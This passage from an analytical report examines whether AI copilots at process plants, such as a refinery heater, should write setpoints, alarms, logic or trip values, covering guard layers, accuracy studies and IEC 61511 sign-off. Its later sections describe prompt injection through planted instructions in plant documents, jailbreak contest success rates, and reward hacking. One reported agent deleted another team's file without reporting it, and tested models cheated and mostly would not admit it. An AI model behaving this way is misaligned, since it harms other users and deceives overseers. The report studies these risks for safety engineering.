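Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built such a layer for a real air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, where language-model agents changed setpoints on the running equipment. Every command goes through the same code, which checks in order:

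- whether the run's list of allowed settings includes this one;
- whether the value is within its permitted range;
- whether a person has written to the plant recently;
- whether the change respects limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the wait since the last change.

If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and records it. It also records the commands it refuses. In 12 of 14 live runs, the agents brought the controlled variable into its target band.

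On the heater, such a layer might permit setpoint steps of at most 2 °C, ten minutes apart, between 350 and 375 °C. The setpoint could then never leave that range or move faster than 12 °C an hour, whatever the model produced. No setpoint error could exceed 25 °C, which provides the bound that Du and Chan's template requires. The engineers would still have to use ordinary control engineering to show that the temperature loop can handle any sequence of setpoints inside those limits.

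The layer can either clamp a bad value or refuse it. If the model outputs a setpoint of 430 °C, a clamp cuts it to 375 °C, the hottest setting allowed, and the heater starts moving towards that in 2 °C steps. Refusing the command leaves the setpoint at 365 °C. Refusal seems the better choice, because an output of 430 °C suggests that the model has misunderstood something. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026) describes a radio system that handles failures similarly. If the model's reply is unusable, a conventional algorithm carries on with the last valid settings. That algorithm is also mathematically guaranteed to keep total transmission power within its limit, whatever the model outputs.

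Tuning and control logic are harder to restrict, because no simple numerical range defines a safe program. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a framework that tests each controller change in simulation before it reaches the machine. The simulation checks the operating limits and how abruptly the motors' torque changes. It also measures control quality, because a change can satisfy every limit and still make the machine run worse. Filters that inspect code also have weaknesses. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) reports that a team working with trapped ions ran 1,932 attack scripts against its own filter for model-written code and found that one stage could be evaded.

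If the checks run in the ordinary control system, the IEC rules also require an analyst to credit them with less than a tenfold reduction in risk, no matter how sound the code is.

#### Permitted values that are wrong

No range or rate limit can catch a value that is permitted but wrong for the situation. Suppose one of several parallel tubes in the heater is partly blocked. Little liquid flows through it, so its metal is already too hot, but the combined outlet still reads 365 °C. The next unit needs hotter feed, so the copilot starts raising the setpoint to 372 °C in small steps, all within the permitted range. The controller adds fuel, and the blocked tube gets hotter. An operator who knew about the blockage would have lowered the setpoint.

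*Agent-authored deposition recipes* describes the same gap in a machine that coats mirrors: its safety layer "constrains the machine but has no model of the deposition process". The researchers therefore judge the finished coating separately. A plant can add similar rules, such as one that blocks any increase while a tube's metal temperature is high, but somebody has to foresee the situation and the plant needs a working sensor in the right place. The company could also narrow the permitted range to 363 to 367 °C, which would reduce the harm from a wrong value but also rule out most useful changes. Rate limits similarly reduce harm but delay useful corrections. A copilot that correctly recognised the blocked tube and tried to lower the setpoint by 15 °C would need more than an hour.

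## How often language models get control tasks right

Risk analysts have a rough figure for how often operators fail, but usually none for copilots. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models get control tasks right. Whether a score supports giving a copilot write authority depends on what happened to the model's output and where the test took place.

In some experiments, the model drafts control logic for an engineer to check later. A mistake adds some review time and reaches the plant only if the reviewer misses it. In other experiments, the model's commands go to the equipment or the simulation without a person approving them, so every wrong command affects the process unless an automatic check stops it.

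The tests also took place in three kinds of setting. A laboratory rig has real sensors, noise and delays, but it is usually small and harmless. A simulator can repeat a dangerous fault hundreds of times, but it contains only the faults somebody programmed. A running plant has worn valves, mislabelled signals and faults nobody expected, but engineers can't overheat a refinery heater to test a copilot, and serious faults happen too rarely to wait for.

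### Drafting control logic

Before engineers program a distributed control system, the customer usually supplies a control narrative, a prose document that describes how each part of the plant should behave. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes an ABB tool that uses GPT-5 to turn these narratives into diagrams of connected function blocks. The researchers tested it on 10 narratives for plants such as a refinery, a paper mill and a desalination intake, using each of the narratives' 65 sections as a test case. They compared GPT-5's diagrams with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed.

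GPT-5 chose the right control strategy in all 65 cases. A control strategy is a standard arrangement of blocks, such as one that holds two flows in a fixed ratio. GPT-5 also got 98.6 percent of the strategies' connections and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In the other five settings, it either missed a value that the narrative specified or made one up.

The 98.6 percent figure covers only the connections that belong to the control strategy. Each reference diagram had two to five of these, out of a total of 3 to 68 connections. Most of the rest were "glue logic", the conditions and timers that, for example, stop a pump when a tank is full. The researchers did not score glue logic because engineers can write the same condition correctly in many ways, and two correct versions would match only by chance. A reversed condition, like the missing tilde in the burner logic, would therefore not be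 scored.

The test was also easier than a real project in some respects. A language model had written the narratives from textbook passages and plant drawings, although engineers checked that they resembled customers' documents. Real narratives can be incomplete or contradict themselves. The researchers used a simplified library of 13 function blocks, and when the library did not support a safety feature, GPT-5 sometimes devised its own logic and sometimes left the feature out. Nobody ran the finished diagrams in a simulation. The researchers also tried the tool on several customer projects and found the same quality on self-contained passages with a single strategy, but gave no figures.

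ABB's researchers estimate that the tool saves 94 to 96 percent of the labour, comparing 5 minutes of corrections with 86 to 128 minutes for drawing a diagram by hand. Neither time includes the engineer's review of whether the logic does what it should, which takes a median of 43 minutes and is necessary either way. With the review included, the comparison is 48 minutes against 128 to 171, a saving of 63 to 72 percent. That would still be a large saving, but the researchers assumed that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it, and did not time anyone doing it.

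Kersting and Benndorf have not yet measured the accuracy of the copilot they built for their disc-sorting machine. They show one conversation, in which two versions of a program compiled and the engineer loaded the result into the PLC. They plan to compare the copilot with one that has no information about the plant.

An earlier system they cite went beyond compilation to formal verification, a mathematical check that a program meets its stated requirements. With GPT-4o, it produced verifiable programs for 68 percent of the easy tasks and 42 percent of the medium ones in a set of 23. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

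### From one connection to a whole design

The chance of at least one error grows with the number of connections in a design, as it does with the number of writes. If a design has 50 connections and each has an independent 98.6 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49 percent.

Errors in the connections are probably not independent, because one misunderstanding can cause several. If the model confuses two valves, for example, everything attached to them may be wrong. In an extreme case, the 50 connections might form ten groups of five, with each group either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance of a perfect design would then be 0.986¹⁰, or about 87 percent, but every faulty design would have at least five wrong connections.

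The connections also differ in difficulty, which could lower the result. ABB's figure comes from standard connections that appear in many textbooks. If a model got the less standard glue logic right only 95 percent of the time, a design with 50 such connections would be error-free about 8 percent of the time. The 49 percent is therefore an illustration, and the figure for a real design could be well above or below it.

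For a draft, the number of errors left after review matters more. If a reviewer catches nine errors in ten, the chance that a given connection is wrong falls from 1.4 to 0.14 percent, and about 7 percent of 50-connection designs would still contain an error. ABB's researchers did not measure how many mistakes engineers make when they draw the same diagrams by hand, so it is unknown whether that is worse than current practice.

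### Commands on laboratory equipment

A language model that controls equipment has to handle a process that keeps changing while the model works out its answer. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested this on two small electric heaters, one with a fan blowing on it. The model had to keep their average temperature at a target. GPT-3.5's average error was about 1.0 degree, compared with 0.8 for a PID controller, the standard algorithm for this kind of task. In a simulation of the heaters, the errors were 0.6 degrees for GPT-3.5, 0.8 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for the PID controller.

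Each decision on the real heaters took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. Meanwhile, the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the model was working with outdated temperatures. It also made mistakes in physics. In one series of predictions, its estimate was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, and in one worked example it left out the heat the heaters lose to the room.

These models are now old, so the errors are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But even a much better model would have little to improve in a simple temperature loop, since a PID controller already handles it well and responds at once.

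The same researchers also tested planning by generating 180 random maps of operating states and the permitted moves between them, with up to 25 states, and asking the models for a route from a fault to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections from a checking program. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30 percent of the largest maps. The researchers had told the models not to repeat failed routes, but most of the retries repeated one. The test involved no physical process, and an ordinary search algorithm would solve all of these puzzles.

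In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) connected a language model to a laboratory production line through a digital twin, a software representation of the equipment. The twin supplied the model with information about what each module could do and passed commands to the machines. Xia gave the system 50 tasks in ordinary language, and 88 percent of the resulting plans ran successfully on the line.

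In each of the 100 cases in a second test, the model read a series of events and chose the next command, which Xia compared with a reference answer. GPT-4o was right in 81 percent of cases. It made no mistakes in routine operation, but chose correctly in only 41 percent of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one example, a conveyor did not move forward. The right response was to alert a supervisor, but the model chose to run the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam. That is a sensible guess, but it could injure someone who is already reaching in to clear the jam by hand.

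After further training on examples from the same production line, GPT-4o got all 100 cases right, but one Mistral model's score on exceptions fell from 19 to 9 percent. The GPT-4o result is encouraging for faults a company has seen before, but an operating company has few or no examples of the faults it most needs help with. Xia recommends such training only where engineers can describe the range of situations in advance.

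### Faults in simulated plants

Researchers have tested newer models mainly in simulators. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor, and ran each fault ten times with each of two models. Other software had already identified the fault, so the model only had to choose a recovery. The system tested each proposal in a simulation before applying it. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the tanks and 28 of 30 on the reactor, while the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 and 23. A run counted as a failure if the model used up its retries, though a conventional fallback may then have kept the reactor running.

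The hardest test of a 2026 model comes from SABIC, a chemical company. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers often use to compare methods. The language model supervised the ordinary control loops and made autonomous writes, meaning that nobody approved its decisions. It could move setpoints within limits, switch on protective logic that engineers had prepared, start an approved procedure, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not operate valves directly.

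Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, for up to 48 simulated hours per run. Five scenarios needed no action, five would trip the plant without intervention, and three required a change in product that the basic controls could not deliver.

| Supervisor | Runs kept within safety limits (of 39) | Runs with a correct diagnosis | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic controls only | 24 | – | – |
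| Conventional controls designed by an expert | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 85% | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | $0.07 |

This is good evidence that current models can handle a plant-wide upset. As Alhazmi argues, it also counts against the view that language models are too random for such work. But the case for giving them write authority is weaker than the table suggests, because a fixed set of rules kept the plant within limits just as often. Switching on protective logic that Alhazmi had deliberately left off alone saved the plant in all the dangerous scenarios, so an operating company could get the same protection by leaving that logic on.

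Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rule table did so in only 2. Accurate diagnosis is useful in an advisory-only copilot too. But a run counted as correct if the model gave the right diagnosis at any of up to 12 consultations, so an operator who acted on the first diagnosis might be wrong more often than these scores imply.

There were also only 15 dangerous runs. Even if they had been independent, zero failures in 15 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 18 percent, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 5 percent. That would be worse than the usual one in 10 for operators, so the experiment can't show that the model does better than they do. The runs were not really independent, because they were five scenarios repeated with different measurement noise. Alhazmi did not test human operators on the same faults.

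#### How the failures happened

The four versions caused three trips in 156 runs. One trip occurred after GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have passed without any action, and its changes drained a vessel. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, though only that run ended badly. An advisory-only copilot with the same tendency would give operators advice they didn't need, and they might start to ignore it.

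In another trip, Sonnet-5 at low reasoning effort blamed a sticking valve for a problem that a change in the feed had caused. At high effort, it found the real cause and kept the plant running. This single case does not establish how much reasoning effort matters in general, but it suggests that a company should repeat its tests if it lowers this setting to save money.

Automatic checks prevented none of the three trips. The software compared each proposal with fixed limits and simulated the effects of most proposals over the next six hours, but every step that led to a trip was acceptable on its own. The checks also did not explain the model's success in the Sonnet-5 runs at high effort, because when Alhazmi repeated those runs without them, the plant again stayed within limits in all 39. Such checks are useful, but they can't replace evidence about the model's judgment.

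Results also depended on the information the model received. An early version of its status report listed the target and measured values for product composition, but not the difference between them. With that version, the model did not act on a requested change in any of the three runs of one scenario, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the report included the difference, the model corrected it every time. A success rate therefore applies to the combination of model, data and permitted actions, and a company that copies only the model can't assume it will get the same result.

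### Evidence from running plants

Joo and Kim's experiment is the only one covered so far that let a language model change settings on a real process plant. Its 14 live runs show that the method can work with real equipment, but they are too few to estimate how often rare, dangerous failures occur. Fu and Gabriel's assistant does not write to the control system, so its record at two power plants can show only how useful its explanations are.

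Alhazmi points out that no published study has measured how much worse this kind of control performs in reality than in simulation. An operating company could collect some of the missing evidence without giving a copilot write authority, by running it on live data, recording the commands it would have sent and comparing them with what the operators did. This would reveal obvious mistakes and needless interventions, but where the copilot and the operators disagreed, it could not show how the plant would have responded to the copilot's choice.

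### Manipulated input

People who test a model's accuracy usually assume that nobody has tampered with the text it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text so that the model follows them instead of its user's. This is possible because, as Xia describes it, software combines the developer's instructions with the current information into a single input text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat the two differently.

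A plant copilot may read supplier manuals, maintenance notes and shift logs, many of which come from people outside the control room. If one of these documents contained planted instructions, an advisory-only copilot might give the operator false advice, while one with write authority might act on the instructions itself. A copilot that reads only measurements and a fixed description of the plant, like the one in Alhazmi's experiment, gives an attacker much less opportunity. But it can't look anything up in a manual, which is one of the main things people want a copilot to do.

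Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, includes contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In the November contest, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent against the least resistant. At the 0.3 percent rate, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

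These contests did not involve plant equipment, so their rates do not apply directly to plants. They show that a high score on control tasks is not evidence that a model can resist an attack. The limits on what a copilot may write matter more here than its accuracy, because they hold regardless of what the model has read.

### Shortcuts and changes of model

An agent can also reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a flaw in the measure of success. Suppose an operating company asks a copilot to reduce the number of alarms on the example heater. The company wants it to find out why the outlet keeps getting too hot, but the copilot could instead raise the alarm limit from 375 to 388 °C. The alarms would stop, and a test that counted alarms would record a success.

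*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test that measures how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary computer tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

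Cheating rates vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which belong to the same generation, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent respectively. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures do not predict what a model would do in a control room, where the tasks and permissions are different, but they show that models that seem equally capable can behave very differently when a shortcut is available.

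Instructions that forbid shortcuts do not reliably prevent them. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which it defined as leaving the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five models it tested cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute's automated monitor may also have missed some instances. Withholding permission to change alarm limits prevents a plant copilot from raising one as a shortcut.

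These differences matter for a copilot's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough for a particular use. When the vendor replaces the underlying model, tests of reliability, resistance to attack and shortcut-taking all have to start again, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

A newer model is not necessarily better at handling every fault. In the reactor simulation by Vyas and colleagues, the newer GPT-4.1-mini handled a stuck cooling valve in all ten runs, while GPT-4o-mini did so in four. With a fouled cooling surface, the newer model succeeded in eight runs and the older one in nine. That one-run difference may be chance, but a company that looked only at the average across faults would not see it.

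Developers nevertheless have good reasons to make models easy to replace. ABB's drafting tool lets the user choose the model so that it can use the best one available, and Xia recommends designing agents so that engineers can swap the model without changing the rest of the system. This is mostly an advantage for a tool that only produces drafts, because an engineer still reviews each one. If the tool made autonomous writes, the operating company would have to repeat the relevant tests before each replacement. It could do that only if the vendor announced the change in advance and kept the old model available until the tests were finished.

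## Competence and sign-off under IEC 61511

Even excellent test results would not determine who may authorise a change to a plant. IEC 61511 addresses that question for the safety instrumented system. Defenders of the advisory-only rule can argue that the standard leaves such changes to competent people who are accountable for them. This argument is strong for the example heater's trip value, but the other four writes fall partly or wholly outside the standard.

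### What the standard covers

IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the current text of the standard's main part, applies to a safety instrumented system from the first hazard study to its removal from service. It covers industries including chemicals, oil and gas, pulp and paper, pharmaceuticals, food and drink, and non-nuclear power generation. It applies only to safety functions that need at least safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four levels of required reliability.

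Factories that assemble products mostly follow machinery standards instead of IEC 61511. Two of these, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require the formal assessments that IEC 61511 does, according to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a British industry guide. Arguments based on IEC 61511 therefore have little relevance to a copilot for a car assembly line.

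IEC standards are voluntary, but IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a technical report explaining the current edition of IEC 61511, describes the standard as a regulatory requirement in a growing number of countries. A government's own process safety rules take precedence over it. In Britain, under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, a major-hazard site's safety report should name the standard its safety systems follow, and justify the choice if it is not a recognised one such as IEC 61511.

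IEC 61511 relies heavily on competence because many of the failures it is meant to prevent have no usable failure rate. Hardware breaks down at a roughly constant rate that engineers can estimate, but systematic failures, which are mistakes in specification, programming or maintenance, do not. The 61508 Association says that at least 90 percent of safety-function failures are preventable to some degree. The standard deals with these through competent staff, reviews, tests and records.

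IEC 61511 requires other people to check a design engineer's work. It does not require a figure for how often the engineer makes mistakes, and nobody has a reliable one. Those people can check a copilot's draft in the same way, which partly answers the objection that nobody knows how often a copilot fails.

### What the standard requires of people

Clause 5.2.2.2 requires the people, departments and organisations involved in a safety system to be competent to carry out the activities for which they are accountable. The factors to consider include knowledge and experience of the process and its equipment, safety engineering, the law, and the consequences of a failure. The competence required depends on the task. In an example from the 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines*, someone who installs a pressure transmitter must be able to do that job but need not be an expert in functional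 safety.

The second edition, from 2016, made these duties stricter. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that companies must now document competence, have a procedure for managing it, and reassess people periodically and whenever someone new takes over a role. IEC's technical report adds that several people can share responsibility for carrying out a task, but only one person can be accountable for it, meaning "ultimately answerable".

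Clause 5.2.6.1 requires functional safety assessments, in which a team examines the evidence and judges whether the safety system delivers the risk reduction the plant needs. In the first edition, which IEC published in 2003, the team must include at least one senior competent person who was not involved in the design, though that person does not have to lead it. The fifth of the five assessment stages covers modifications. The 61508 Association advises that this assessment must start before work begins on site and can end only after the company has retested the modified system.

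In practice, most companies do not perform all five stages of functional safety assessment, according to *Which FSAs do I have to perform*, an article from the safety consultancy exida. So a company that keeps its copilot away from the safety system because of IEC 61511 may not fully follow the standard in its own engineering.

Clause 17 governs modifications. In the 2003 text, a company must have procedures for authorising and controlling changes (17.2.1), analyse how a proposed change would affect safety (17.2.3), and obtain proper authorisation before any work begins (17.2.4). Qualified, trained staff must do the work (17.2.6). The same clause recommends, but does not require, that the company notify affected people and train them on the change. If the analysis shows an effect on safety, the company returns to the earliest stage of the system's life that the change affects. For a new trip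 value, that could mean reopening the hazard study. The second edition kept clause 17 and added change-management requirements in clauses 5.2.6.1.9 and 5.2.6.2.5.

### The argument from sign-off

The case against letting a copilot change the safety system runs like this:

1. Only a competent, accountable person may authorise a change to the safety system.
2. A copilot is not a competent, accountable person.
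3. Therefore a copilot may not make such a change unless such a person has authorised it.

The standard supports the first premise, though no single sentence states it. Clause 17.2.4 requires "proper authorization" without specifying whose, and the standard leaves each company to assign responsibilities. But clause 5.2.2.2 requires competence for authorising a change, and IEC's technical report assigns each decision to one accountable individual. A company that let software authorise changes would have no accountable individual for those decisions.

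Whether a copilot is competent is partly a matter of evidence. A language model might well pass a written examination in safety engineering of the kind people already take. INERIS's *Certification Reference Framework of Persons in Functional Safety*, for example, describes a French scheme that trains engineers in IEC 61511, evaluates them and reassesses them periodically.

But knowledge is only part of competence. The 61508 Association wants assessors to notice what is missing, because the most serious failings tend to be in areas nobody has addressed. It warns that people who work beyond their experience are often unaware of what they don't know. Similarly, a copilot may fail to detect that its documents leave something out. This is a reason to doubt today's copilots, but better models and data could weaken it.

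Accountability is a stronger reason than competence to keep copilots advisory, because it does not depend on skill. After an accident, a regulator can question the engineer who authorised a trip value, and the company can withdraw the engineer's authority to approve such changes. Neither makes sense for a language model, however accurate. Even if a company made an engineer accountable for everything its copilot does, the engineer would still have to see a new trip value before the copilot applied it, because clause 17 requires an impact analysis and authorisation before each modification.

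The argument therefore justifies banning autonomous writes to the safety system, but not banning a copilot from drafting changes or sending authorised changes to the controller. A company that also bans these uses needs other reasons, such as the security risk of connecting a copilot to safety equipment.

#### Software tools and verification

IEC 61511 does not bar software tools. Engineers already use them to write, compile and test safety programs, and the current edition has separate clauses on checking those programs (12.5) and on the methods and tools for writing them (12.6). The 2003 edition required companies to assess each tool to a degree that depended on its effect on safety. The evidence it mentions includes a tool's operating history and known defects.

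A compiler can have a useful record of this kind, since thousands of engineers may use the same version for years and report its faults. A copilot's record is less useful if the vendor replaces the model every few months, or if an error depends on how someone worded a request. A company that uses a copilot to draft safety logic would therefore have to rely mainly on checking each draft.

The 2003 edition requires a full proof test after any change to a safety system's logic, unless review and partial testing show that the change is correct. A proof test physically checks that the sensors, logic and valves work together. Testing the burner logic with low flow through the tubes would expose a missing tilde, but such a test may be impractical on a running plant. In that case, the 61508 Association says, the assessor has to judge whether the remaining checks are sufficient for the risk, which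 again requires a competent person.

#### What counts as approval

A copilot that applies a change once a user clicks to confirm it does not meet these requirements. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* describes the usual procedure, in which a competent person or team writes the impact assessment and another competent, independent person reviews and approves it. If a copilot drafted the assessment and one engineer approved it, only one person would have checked the change instead of two. An engineer would first have to adopt the draft as their own work, and a colleague would then have to review it.

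Operators also need to know about the change. The 2003 edition requires training to ensure that they understand the trip points in their area and what happens when the system acts on them. If the copilot raised the heater's trip point from 390 to 400 °C overnight, the morning shift would be wrong about when the heater trips, even if 400 °C were a safe value.

Letting a copilot change the trip value would save very little time, because an engineer can enter the new number in a few minutes. The slow parts are the analysis, reviews and tests that come first. A copilot could help with those by finding the relevant documents or drafting the assessment, and it needs no connection to the controller for that.

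### Approval in advance

A competent person might instead approve a whole class of writes, so that the copilot does not need approval for each one. In ordinary control, companies already do this for their operators. The operating company permitted setpoints from 350 to 375 °C, so an operator can choose 372 °C without a new review. This is sound only if the analysis behind the range holds for the worst value and the worst sequence of moves within it.

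The safety system leaves much less room for approving changes in advance. IEC 61511 exempts a replacement in kind from its change procedures. Primatech quotes the second edition as defining this as an exact duplicate or "an approved substitution that does not require modification". This would cover a new thermometer of an approved type. A new trip value does not qualify because it changes how the system behaves.

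A company could design the safety system with two trip values from the start, for example 380 °C during start-up and 390 °C in normal running, and test both. The standard permits designs like this, and the 2003 edition's checks on a new system include confirming that start-up overrides and bypasses work correctly. Switching between two tested values would count as operating the system rather than modifying it.

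But if a copilot did the switching, it might become part of the safety system, because that system includes every device needed to carry out the safety function. If the heater needed the lower value during start-up and the copilot selected the higher one, the trip would act too late. The copilot's choice would therefore have to be as reliable as the rest of the function, and a company would need far more evidence of that than any of the experiments on copilots provide. A simple switch driven by the burner sequence would do the same job and be easier to justify.

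### The standard and the heater's five writes

IEC 61511 applies most directly to changes to the trip value and least directly to changes to the setpoint. How directly it applies to changes in between depends on what the plant's hazard study assumed and which computer runs the logic.

| Write to the heater | Position under IEC 61511 | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint move inside the range | Outside, if the hazard study covers the whole range | The plant's operating limits |
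| Alarm limit | Relevant if the hazard study relies on the alarm | Management of change |
| Controller tuning | Relevant if it could cause more trips | Management of change, though plants may treat tuning as routine |
| Control logic download | Fully covered if the logic performs a safety function; otherwise relevant if it could cause more trips | Management of change |
| Trip value | Fully covered | Management of change |

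#### Assumptions about the control system

A hazard study estimates how often something could go wrong and how much each layer of protection reduces the risk. It therefore contains assumptions about the basic process control system, even though that system is not the subject of IEC 61511. A note in the 2003 edition advises companies to review changes to the control system, the process or the operating conditions to see whether they alter how often the safety system has to act.

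A setpoint move can have this effect. The heater is 25 °C below its trip at 365 °C but only 18 °C below it at 372 °C, so a disturbance that raises the temperature by 20 °C would trip it only from the higher setpoint. A hazard study that assumed the heater might always run at 375 °C already allows for this. But if the study assumed 365 °C with rare exceptions, a copilot that kept the heater near the top of its permitted range could undermine the study without ever leaving that range.

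The alarm limit matters more, because a study may count the operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. Suppose the study assumes that the temperature control fails dangerously once in 10 years, that the operator fails to respond to one alarm in 10, and that the trip fails one time in 100. All three would fail together about once in 10,000 years. With the alarm at 388 °C, the operator has almost no time to act, so an accident would happen about once in 1,000 years. The safety instrumented system is unchanged, but the risk is ten times the study's estimate.

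IEC 61511 also limits how much risk reduction a plant can credit to its control system. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* gives the maximum as two layers with a combined risk reduction of 100, because the control system is not designed to the safety standard. Primatech explains that if a fault in the control system starts the dangerous sequence, only one further layer in that system may count. That layer must also be independent of whatever started the sequence.

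A copilot with broad permissions could cause two failures at once that the study would have treated as independent. If it can change both the setpoint and the alarm limit, one misunderstanding might lead it to overheat the heater and silence the alarm that would have warned the operator. A company can largely avoid this by letting the copilot change setpoints but not alarms.

Giving the copilot write authority is a change that needs review. Under the second edition, a company's procedures must identify changes elsewhere in the plant that affect the requirements on the safety system. Primatech's examples are a redesign of the basic process control system and a change in staffing. Letting a copilot write setpoints is arguably such a redesign, and if the company then puts fewer operators on each shift, it has also changed staffing. This review happens once, before the copilot starts work, and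 its conclusions can set limits on what the copilot writes.

#### Management of change in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the federal workplace safety agency OSHA has a rule on hazardous processes, 29 CFR 1910.119. It applies to sites with more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals, which includes refineries. A gas-fired power station whose only such chemical is its own fuel is generally exempt. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, except replacements in kind. Before any change, the employer must address five matters:

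- the technical basis for the change;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any modifications to operating procedures;
- how long the change will last;
- who has to authorise it.

The rule covers several writes that IEC 61511 may not. A non-binding appendix counts "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" among equipment changes. On that reading, a new alarm limit and a logic download both need the procedure, whatever the hazard study assumed. Tuning is less clear, because a new gain is neither a new program nor an alarm change. Kern observes that engineers and even operators may routinely change some control settings, which suggests that many plants treat tuning as ordinary work.

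Under the rule, employers must document the safe upper and lower limits of their process and write procedures that explain the consequences of leaving the operating limits. Changing those limits is a change to the process, but moving a setpoint within them is operation. Moving the heater from 365 to 372 °C would therefore be permitted as operation, whether a copilot or an operator did it.

Paragraph (l) requires the employer to define the authorisation requirements but does not state that a person must approve each change, which leaves some room for approval in advance. An engineer could analyse a range of gains for the heater's temperature loop, show that the loop stays stable throughout, and authorise any value inside that range. Logic is harder to approve this way because it has no simple range, but a company could approve a few tested programs and let the copilot switch between them.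 Alhazmi's simulated plant worked partly like this, with protective logic that engineers had prepared and the model could turn on. Letting the copilot write new logic and download it unseen would be much harder to reconcile with the rule, since nobody would have considered that program's technical basis or safety effect.

The European Union's Seveso III directive, 2012/18/EU, sets similar but more general duties for major-hazard sites. A company's safety management system must include procedures for planning modifications to installations, processes and storage, and its procedures for safe operation must cover alarm management. Before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the company must review its safety documents, update them where necessary and inform the authorities. Britain's COMAH regulations contain corresponding duties. Neither the directive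 nor the regulations mention copilots or require individual approval of every setting, so the company's own procedure again largely determines which writes need a signature.

#### Professional engineers' seals

Some engineering documents also need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. US states issue these licences, and an engineer may generally seal only work done under his or her "responsible charge". The model law of NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work. An engineer who sealed a copilot's control design without examining it would be vouching for work that nobody had supervised. The duty still allows the engineer to use the copilot for a draft and then check it thoroughly.

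This duty covers fewer plant changes than the phrase "professional sign-off" suggests. Engineers seal drawings, specifications and reports, not an operator's choice of setpoint. Many states also exempt engineers who work on their own employer's facilities. California, for example, exempts work by manufacturing companies, public utilities and other industrial corporations on their own products, systems or services, except for civil engineering. An outside contractor who redesigns the heater's controls may therefore need a licensed engineer's seal where the refinery's own staff would not. Sealing duties give some firms a reason to review a copilot's designs, but they can't explain a general rule against letting copilots write to the control system.

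### Standards for AI in safety functions

IEC 61511 has no rules written for language models, and standards bodies are still working on rules for AI in functional safety generally. The main document published so far is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). As a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps to design safety functions.

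A copilot that moves the heater's setpoint with an ordinary trip in place fits the second arrangement, and one that drafts trip logic fits the third. The report thus treats AI control of equipment as something engineers can protect against by conventional means, a position closer to conditional write authority than to a ban.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, its first part covers the same three arrangements and includes AI that helps verify safety functions. The third part gives examples of use. Its entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. A company that wants to use a copilot for safety engineering in late 2026 therefore has guidance but no finished requirements.

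IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, is also close to a new edition. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the main changes to that part, including a clarification of how the standard applies to AI, more detailed competence requirements, and new requirements on how independent the people who check safety work must be.

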